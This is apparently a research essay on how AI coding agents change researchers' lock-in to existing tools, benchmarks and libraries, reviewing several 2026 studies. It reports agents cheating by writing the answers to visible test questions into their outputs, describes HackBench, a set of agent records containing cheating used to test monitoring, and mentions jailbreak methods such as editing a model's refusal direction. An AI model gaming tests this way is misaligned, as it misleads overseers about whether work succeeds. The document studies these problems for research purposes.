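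In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose faster ways of training a small language model, rewarding it for immediate results. An automated system turned each proposal into code, ran it for 25 minutes and scored the result. If the code failed, the proposal scored zero.

Two simple changes, replacing a normalisation step and averaging the weights from several points in training, made up 51 of the 128 proposals in a batch at the start and 119 after 68 rounds of training. The average score had risen, but the best score showed no clear improvement. Proposals that followed longer reasoning had more often failed to run, and Si and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid complicated ideas for this reason. Scoring failed code as zero treats a problem with the software as a problem with the idea, which is the mistake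 that Hooker's stronger claim describes.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about tools, because it could not reward a proposal in a later round. Short runs don't always narrow research this much. The same team also tried an evolutionary search, which kept earlier results, combined the best ideas and reserved some proposals for new ones. Within ten rounds it cut the time needed to reach a target from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution, from a public contest, took 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models than the training experiment, so the method may not be the only reason it did better.

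### Tools that improve with use

The simple model also assumes that existing tools don't change, although people fix bugs and add features as they use them. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models what happens when each adoption makes a technology more valuable. If all adopters have the same needs, the first picks whichever technology is better at the time. That choice improves the technology, so the next adopter picks it too, and nobody adopts the rival. This can happen even if everyone would have done better by choosing the rival from the start.

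In a more realistic version, half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If that preference is worth *g*, and each earlier adoption adds *r* to a technology's value, an adopter who prefers B will still choose A once

*n*A − *n*B > *g*/*r*

where *n* is the number of earlier adopters. If *g* is five times *r*, a lead of six is enough, and from then on everybody chooses A. The order of arrival decides which technology gets that lead first. With these numbers it takes 36 choices on average. A small subsidy can't rescue the loser afterwards because it would have to cover the whole gap, which keeps growing. The later journal article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make this lock-in worse.

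Increasing returns limit how long researchers can delay choosing B, even if its tool is cheap. With *F* at 8, choosing B is worth 1.84 times as much as choosing A. If use makes A's experiments 5% more valuable each research round, that advantage disappears after 13 rounds. Agents get through rounds quickly, so cheap labour makes B's tool cheaper but also leaves less time to choose B.

But the advantage a tool gains from use doesn't have to keep growing. Arthur notes that if the gains run out, both competing technologies can survive. Interpretability libraries may reach that point, since a library that already supports every popular model gains less from another user. Agents can also give a new library much of what an old one acquired through use, such as tests, documentation and bug fixes.

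Benchmarks have another kind of advantage that is harder to copy, because their scores are useful partly for comparison with earlier results. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* describes a similar effect in railways, where a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. Agents could write a better benchmark in a day, but somebody would have to rerun the earlier methods on it to make them comparable. That takes computing time and access to the models, so Arthur's argument probably applies more strongly to benchmarks than to libraries.

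### A rewrite in 11 days

One of Arthur's examples of lock-in is FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. AI agents have since made it much easier to change languages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript with 535,496 lines of code, from the language Zig to Rust. He had regarded the choice of language as practically irreversible for such a project, and he estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers a year. With up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once, the rewrite took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model fees.

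He first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried the process on three files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new version, two others looked for faults and a fourth fixed them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents translated the whole program in about two days, but none of the new code compiled. Most of the remaining time was spent fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and getting the tests to pass.

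The three engineer-years are Sumner's own estimate, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. Even so, the saving is large enough that the tenfold reduction in the worked example looks modest for this kind of job.

But the rewrite was unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, and Bun's test suite made more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation. Someone building the first tool for a new alignment idea has no old version to copy and no trusted tests.

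Tests also miss some faults. After Sumner merged the new code, users and developers found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, and he says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one, a necessary step ran in the version for developers but was missing from the version for users. A similar fault in a research library could change results without causing a crash, as the update Dumas described did.

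### Interpretability tools built by agents

Agents can also design new tools, at least where people have defined what a good one does. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to invent statistical models for tabular data and make them easy for other AI agents to understand. Existing tools often produce charts meant for people, which agents may struggle to read.

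The coding agent repeatedly edited one file and received two scores. The first measured how accurately its design predicted results on 65 datasets. The second was the share of questions that a language model could answer from the design's printed description alone. In one question, the language model had to say what the design would predict for some given inputs.

The most accurate existing method had an average rank of 0.16, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, but passed 17% of the questions held back for the final check. One of the new designs nearly matched its accuracy, with a rank of 0.19, and passed 71%. Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the designs to four data-analysis agents. The agents' scores on a benchmark of complete analyses rose by 8 to 73%, and the strongest agent gained the least. Recommending existing packages in the same words helped much less, so the prompting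 doesn't explain the gain.

Repeating the part of the work done with Claude would cost about $300 in subscription fees. For tools like these, *F* is already small.

These designs describe patterns in tables, and nobody has shown that the same process can produce tools for studying a neural network's internals. If it can, those tools might help with the problem reported in *AuditBench*, where agents often made poor use of interpretability tools whose output contained the right evidence.

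The researchers still had to define what counted as understandable, and they wrote 200 test questions based on earlier experiments with people. The coding agents could see 43 of the questions, and some cheated by putting the answers to those 43 in the printed description. The researchers discovered this because the same designs did much worse on the 157 hidden questions. Without the hidden questions, the team might have released tools that only appeared to work.

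### What agents still need from people

The best evidence on how well agents build their own measures comes from *Aligning Autoresearch*, which asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, let two models attempt them, read the results and revised the tasks, for ten rounds. An AI reviewer rejected versions that were invalid, incorrect or impossible to solve.

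In one run the agent had no human guidance and chose its own subject. In others, a person either named the subject in one sentence, or wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 5, which had not helped create any of the benchmarks, on the best one from each run. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Human guidance | Claude Opus 5's score |
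|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Does a reply to a reviewer resolve the criticism? | One sentence | 83.1 |
| The same | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Can a model avoid proposing ideas that have already failed? | One sentence | 90.7 |
| The same | Detailed | 84.4 |

A benchmark on which a leading model scores 98 leaves almost no room for improvement. The agent's own ideas also had basic faults. In one version, the solver could read files that revealed the answers. In another, the tasks were textbook bugs that the models had probably memorised.

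The comparison with the unguided run is weak because there was only one such run and it covered a different subject. The effect of detailed guidance is clearer, though it combines the effects of the instructions and the selected sources. In a third project, on bugs that quietly make training worse, the researchers paused halfway and continued the project from that point in two ways. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the final benchmark when the agent continued alone, and 64.2 when a person gave the agent three instructions about how to build the tasks.

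These results show that people still contributed something the agent lacked, but they don't show that this took much work. Writing a specification, a list of sources and three instructions might take a few days, far less than the 60 out of 100 in the worked example. The researchers also expect agents to need less help as models improve.

A test's designer also knows that it is hard as soon as models fail it, but those failures don't show whether passing would mean that a model is safe, which is what alignment researchers need to know. Checking that a new measure tracks a real danger could therefore take much more work than the guidance in these experiments.

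Agents could take over some of the checking if people could trust them to find one another's mistakes. The same paper tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 records of research agents at work, all of which contain cheating. The typical record has 264 commands, and only one is part of the cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best at identifying those commands, with an average F1 score of 65 out of 100. Most of the cheating was artificial and came from another model, so the score may not carry over to ordinary research. But it suggests that a laboratory can't yet rely entirely on agents to check tools built by other agents.

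Experiments also need things that labour can't replace. Agents can write more efficient code, but they can't make a week's work for a hundred GPUs run in half an hour on one. They can't inspect a closed model's internals unless its owner agrees. Cheap labour may also make computing scarcer, because more agents will need the same chips to run experiments.

### The implementation lottery

Even with every tool available, an idea can fail because an agent coded it badly. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for improving a training method ran successfully when Sonnet coded them itself. When GPT-5 coded Sonnet's ideas, only 42% ran successfully.

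In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible form of this problem, in which the code runs but its score depends on who wrote it. The title refers to how evidence about an idea varies from one implementation to another. To measure this variation, they wrote short specifications of ideas for classifying data in tables, such as a rule for when to stop training. Each specification fixed the main mechanism and left other choices open. Agents then wrote separate programs from the same specifications, in 3,048 attempts across 31 small tasks.

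In the main follow-up, programs for the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point in accuracy, which is enough to change which of two similar ideas looks better. This variation also makes the winning idea look better than it is. The researchers chose the best program in one test and compared it, on new data, with fresh programs for the same idea. It scored higher by an average of 0.38 points with one type of agent and 0.45 with another, though a few tasks accounted for most of this and the typical difference was only about 0.03 points. Still, a high place on a leaderboard can partly reflect good code, and a team that codes the idea again may get a smaller gain.

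Testing several versions of each idea is an obvious precaution. Five versions of each of four ideas means writing 20 programs instead of four. Based on the times Ning and colleagues report, one program took roughly 50 to 60 seconds to write, check and run once, so the total rises from three or four minutes to between 16 and 19. The extra versions brought no clear benefit on these tasks. The average loss from choosing the wrong idea stayed the same with one type of agent and fell from 0.41 to 0.27 points with the other, a drop that could be chance.

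Alignment experiments cost much more to repeat. At the limit Chen and colleagues set, the methods for one fault needed about 75 hours of GPU time, and five versions of each method would need about 375 hours. Agents can write the extra code cheaply, but most of the added cost is for computing.

The differences between versions may also be larger for unfamiliar tools. The tasks in *The Implementation Lottery* used a mature library that agents know well. In *AuditBench*, the wrapper made a large difference to text completion, though perhaps partly because it showed the agent more output.

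Repeated testing could cancel much of the benefit of cheap tools. The team in the earlier example has a budget of 100, and each tool costs 8 and each experiment costs 1. It now has five unproven ideas, one worth twice as much per experiment as A and four worth nothing. Building all five tools costs 40. If one trial of each idea is enough to identify the good one, the team can spend the remaining 55 on it and end up with research worth 112, compared with 100 from A. If each idea needs five versions for a fair trial, only 35 is left after the trials and the total falls to 80, so the team would have done better to stay with A.

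### Which tools will lose their hold?

One reason to expect a large change is that many past obstacles were programming jobs nobody had time to do. Capsule networks lacked fast kernels, and users of TransformerLens waited for volunteers to add new models. Agents can now do this work in days, and unlike people, they don't lose years of expertise when they abandon a library. A laboratory could build tools for several neglected ideas and spend less than it once did on tools for a single idea.

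A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that the bottleneck just moves to human validation and access. In the worked example, these make up 75% of the tool's cost when people build it, and 97% once agents do their share. The same cheap labour also produces more results with existing tools, which makes those tools better and the results harder to ignore. On this view, agents could make research less varied even while they make every new tool cheaper.

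Each argument is right about different tools.

| Tool | What agents can supply | What remains | Effect of cheap labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software libraries, and code for existing chips | Most of the programming and documentation | Checks for silent errors | Large |
| Training data | Artificial examples | Records of real use and human judgements | Moderate |
| Benchmarks | Test items and scoring code | Evidence that the score tracks the danger; comparable earlier results | Small so far |
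| Computing | More efficient code | The chips themselves | Small |
| Access to closed models | Very little | The owner's permission | Almost none |

Hooker's original example was the chip. Agents may help design a new one, but, as with computing, someone still has to pay for its manufacture and wait for it.

The prediction for benchmarks is the least certain. Better models may soon write difficult tests without help, and the study of benchmark creation already suggests that a little human guidance helps a lot. But a laboratory will still need evidence that a good score means a safer model. If that evidence comes mainly from the agents that built the test, the laboratory will have saved money on building it but still won't know whether it works.

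## What would reduce the hold of existing tools, and how could it be measured?

Cheap labour does little to help answer a question when researchers lack a trustworthy benchmark or access to a closed model. Funders, companies and laboratories can address these obstacles directly and change how agents choose among the available tools. Most of the evidence on such remedies comes from outside alignment research.

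### Paying for missing tools

If a funder pays for the first tool for a neglected question, a team choosing between ideas no longer has to count *F*, the cost of building that tool. If the tool is a software library, the programming may now cost very little. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, had agents write libraries from scratch for 15 kinds of programming job, such as reading the options a user types after a command. Three other models then used each library to solve a set of problems. The researchers measured how many tests the solutions passed and how simple they were, with a simplicity score of 100 meaning as simple as an expert's solution.

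| Library | Cost to build | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per problem solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | $9.62 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Established, written by people | – | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.31 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |
| None | – | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |

Programs built with Opus 5.5's libraries were slightly simpler than those built with human-written libraries. But in 11 of the 15 jobs the agents reproduced the human library's basic design, and a neglected research question has no established library to imitate. Also, in Haskell, a less common programming language, about 70% of the agents' libraries scored worse than using no library.

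Funders would therefore do better to pay for what agents can't yet supply, such as people to check that a new benchmark tracks a real danger. They should also pay for instructions and worked examples, because agents may ignore a good tool. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna no instructions beyond using an established library and writing little code, in 24% of trials it never opened the library. It searched for function names it expected, so it missed features it didn't know about. With a more detailed prompt, the share of useful functions it never saw fell from 36% to 5%.

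### Opening up access

Nobody knows what outside researchers would do with the internals of today's closed models, but a change in the rules for laboratory mice offers a parallel. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, agreements with the US National Institutes of Health replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. Mice made by a third method, knock-out, became no easier to get, so they could serve as a comparison group.

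Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, followed the papers that cited each mouse's original description and estimated

effect of openness = (change for Cre-lox and Onco mice) − (change for knock-out mice)

Openness brought in new researchers and led to more diverse research. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the study, describes one measure of diversity, the number of keywords that no earlier paper on the same mouse had used. New keywords became rarer over time for knock-out mice, as they usually do, but increased for the other two kinds after the agreements. Most of the new citations came from newcomers.

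Murray and colleagues' mouse study is good evidence that cheaper access can change what researchers study, not just how much they publish, but it transfers imperfectly to AI. The study found that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice. AI companies, however, depend on income from their models, and stolen weights could do far more damage than misused mice. Remote services like NDIF avoid handing over the weights, though a company would still have to pay for engineering, security and computing.

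Access alone may also not be enough. Orgad and colleagues list specialised libraries as a separate barrier, because outsiders often lack the expertise to use them. In the auditing experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box tools helped less than black-box tools with a good wrapper. A company that opens its models should therefore expect to pay for usable tools too.

### Rules and a separate budget

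A written rule is the easiest remedy, and Zhu and colleagues found that agents followed written rules far more reliably than code examples. The rules worked equally well in the task description and in the instruction file that an agent loads automatically, so a laboratory could write a rule once and use it in every project.

But the rules that Zhu and colleagues tested named the exact alternative the agent should use. Someone has to know the alternative before writing such a rule, so these rules are better at correcting a known bad habit than at finding a neglected method. Zhu and colleagues did not test a rule that leaves the judgement to the agent, such as "depart from the supplied code when it doesn't suit the question". If agents departed from the supplied code often, the laboratory would also end up with inconsistent code.

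An agent judged on its current score is also at a disadvantage if it spends time building tools that will be useful only later. A separate budget for building tools addresses this problem. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, five agents each work for 48 hours at about $4 an hour in model fees, so reserving a tenth of that time for tools would cost about $96 per team.

The agents would need a different score for this work, and the library experiment suggests one. Orlanski and colleagues judged a library entirely by how well other agents did with it:

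score = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity

Squaring the first term prioritizes correctness. A solution that passes 80% of the tests and is as simple as the expert's scores 0.64, slightly less than a solution that passes every test but is one and a half times the size. An alignment laboratory could similarly credit a new tool with what later teams discover by using it, although the laboratory would have to wait for those results.

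The budget should have an upper limit, because agents can also build too many tools. Station is a research environment for AI agents, and its designers warn the agents against "building endless diagnostic, utility, or audit tools", which they list among the activities that absorb effort without leading to discoveries.

### Prompts that question assumptions

Station is also the best example of prompting agents to question their shared assumptions. Its six agents, running models from three companies, choose their own projects, run experiments and publish papers for one another. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the agents the questions behind three recent machine-learning papers but withheld the papers. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 14 to 21% for two other research systems.

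Du and Chung used two mechanisms to counter the streetlight effect, in which researchers pursue the questions that are easiest to investigate. First, a supervising agent keeps the others on their chosen projects for at least 60 rounds of a 300-round run. Second, every 50 rounds, each agent must review its own work as if it were an outside expert, using a prompt drawn at random from 11. Under the "Diversity" prompt, the agent must list up to three technical assumptions that everyone is relying on without question, then challenge at least one by experiment.

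Nobody has measured the effect of the Diversity prompt. Du and Chung removed the supervisor and all the reviews together, on one task with three runs, and the share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. They also examined what agents did after each of 92 reviews. If all the prompts were equally likely, only about eight of those reviews used the Diversity prompt. After 71.7% of the reviews, the agent ran experiments that deepened or checked its existing line of work. The supervisor and reviews may therefore have helped mainly by making agents persist rather than try something different.

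The streetlight effect also persisted. In a task on how neural networks remember, agents often worked on improving memory performance, which had a clear score, and paid less attention to explaining how the networks forget. They recovered 41.9% of the findings on that task, the lowest share of the three tasks.

Such a prompt requires only a few extra replies, so it is worth trying, but it could backfire. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes an agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, that took 100 product ideas and made each one bolder. Against the researchers' expectations, the ideas became much less diverse. Human guidance on which problem to solve worked better. Chen and colleagues' novelty test has more evidence behind it than the Diversity prompt. The test, which rejected obvious proposals instead of just asking for original ones, had mixed effects on safety.

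### When shared tools are worth the channelling

A field would lose some benefits if every team used its own tools. Yazdanbakhsh points out that a hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on approaches that researchers can pursue immediately. Shared tools also make results comparable. Orgad and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with other approaches. They welcome MIB, a benchmark that let researchers compare methods in two popular areas of interpretability for the first time.

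Standard tools also make it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the most attractive answer. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that at least one of the two agents it tested explored a wider range of methods than human teams. It concluded that the main challenge was governing this diversity, because the agents' interpretations were easy to steer. Agents therefore don't always keep to a narrow range of methods, and getting them to explore more widely wouldn't always improve the research.

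Evidence is mixed on whether shared tools prevent errors and save money. A widely used library can detect faults that a single team would miss, as Dumas's did after a software update. But in the experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, models without a library passed about as many tests as models with an established one, at less than half the cost per problem. Those problems were small enough to solve without a library, and savings are more likely when hundreds of experiments reuse the same complicated code.

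The case for shared tools is strongest when researchers agree on what to measure, want to know which method does best, and would struggle to notice a mistake in a tool of their own. Comparing ways to reduce sycophancy is one example. The case is weak when nobody yet knows which failures matter, or when the shared tool has a blind spot that makes every team miss the same thing. A laboratory can keep much of the benefit by requiring all teams to report results on a few common tests and letting them choose everything else.

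### A randomised experiment

Hooker concluded that avoiding future hardware lotteries would require an easier way to measure what researchers give up by using existing hardware and software. AI agents make this possible because researchers can have them repeat the same project many times, changing only the tools.

Jailbreaks would be a suitable problem because agents can already use at least two approaches to them. Chen and colleagues' agents combined fine-tuning with editing an internal direction linked to refusal. Every team would get the same target model, literature survey, briefing, computing budget and tests. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have a fine-tuning library already installed, with working examples. The other half would have a library for editing a model's internals, with examples of similar length and quality.

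All the teams could install other tools, because a ban would test whether agents obey rather than whether convenience affects their choices. The briefing would not mention either library, because agents might take a mention as an instruction to use it. A model that didn't know which library a team had would classify each method from its written description, and people would check a sample of the classifications.

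The researchers should also publish their libraries, categories and analysis plan before starting. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that experimenters can otherwise keep changing an agent's tools until they get the result they expect.

Suppose 20% of methods edit the model's internals when the fine-tuning library is installed, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50% when the editing library is installed instead. The number of teams needed in each group is

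*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.2, *p*₂ is 0.5 and *p̄* is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. The answer is just over 38, so each group needs 39 teams. The formula assumes that each team uses a single approach throughout. This is the worst case, but a realistic one given how strongly teams converge, and fewer teams would be enough if they mixed approaches.

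At $960 per team, 78 teams would cost about $75,000 in model fees. If each agent kept one GPU throughout, they would also need up to 18,720 hours of GPU time, which would cost about $56,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Runs of 12 hours might be enough, because the jailbreak teams of Chen and colleagues lost their early variety within about 20 methods, and a team would probably get past that point in that time. This would reduce the model fees to about $19,000. A library's influence might fade just as quickly, so the researchers should compare early and late methods separately.

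### Why count teams, and how to show harm

The experiment would have 390 agents but only 78 independent observations, because teammates read one another's results and copy one another's code. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports that communication can erase the diversity of ideas that agents preserve when they work without seeing one another's answers. Orlanski and colleagues faced a similar problem, because one design flaw in a library could spoil many of the programs that used it. So they treated each library and all the programs written for it as a single observation.

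Treating teammates as independent would produce false discoveries. Suppose each group has eight teams of five agents, and teammates always settle on the same approach. If researchers analysed each group as 40 independent agents, their standard error would be too small by a factor of √5, and a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of roughly 38%.

A clear shift between the groups would show that installed libraries influence research, but not that this does harm. The two approaches might work equally well, in which case the agents were right to use whichever was convenient. To show harm, the researchers would also have to compare each team's best method on tests that no team had optimised for. If one group did clearly worse on these, even though its agents could have installed the other library, the convenient tool would have led them to a worse result.

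The tests must be held out because gains on a single benchmark may not carry over to others, as Chen and colleagues found. They scored each of three jailbreak teams on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method achieved between 24% and 79% of the possible improvement on its team's benchmark, but each team's winner left the average score on three unseen benchmarks almost unchanged.

Harm would probably be harder to detect than channelling. With 39 teams in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in held-out scores of about 0.63 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many teams and about $300,000 in model fees.
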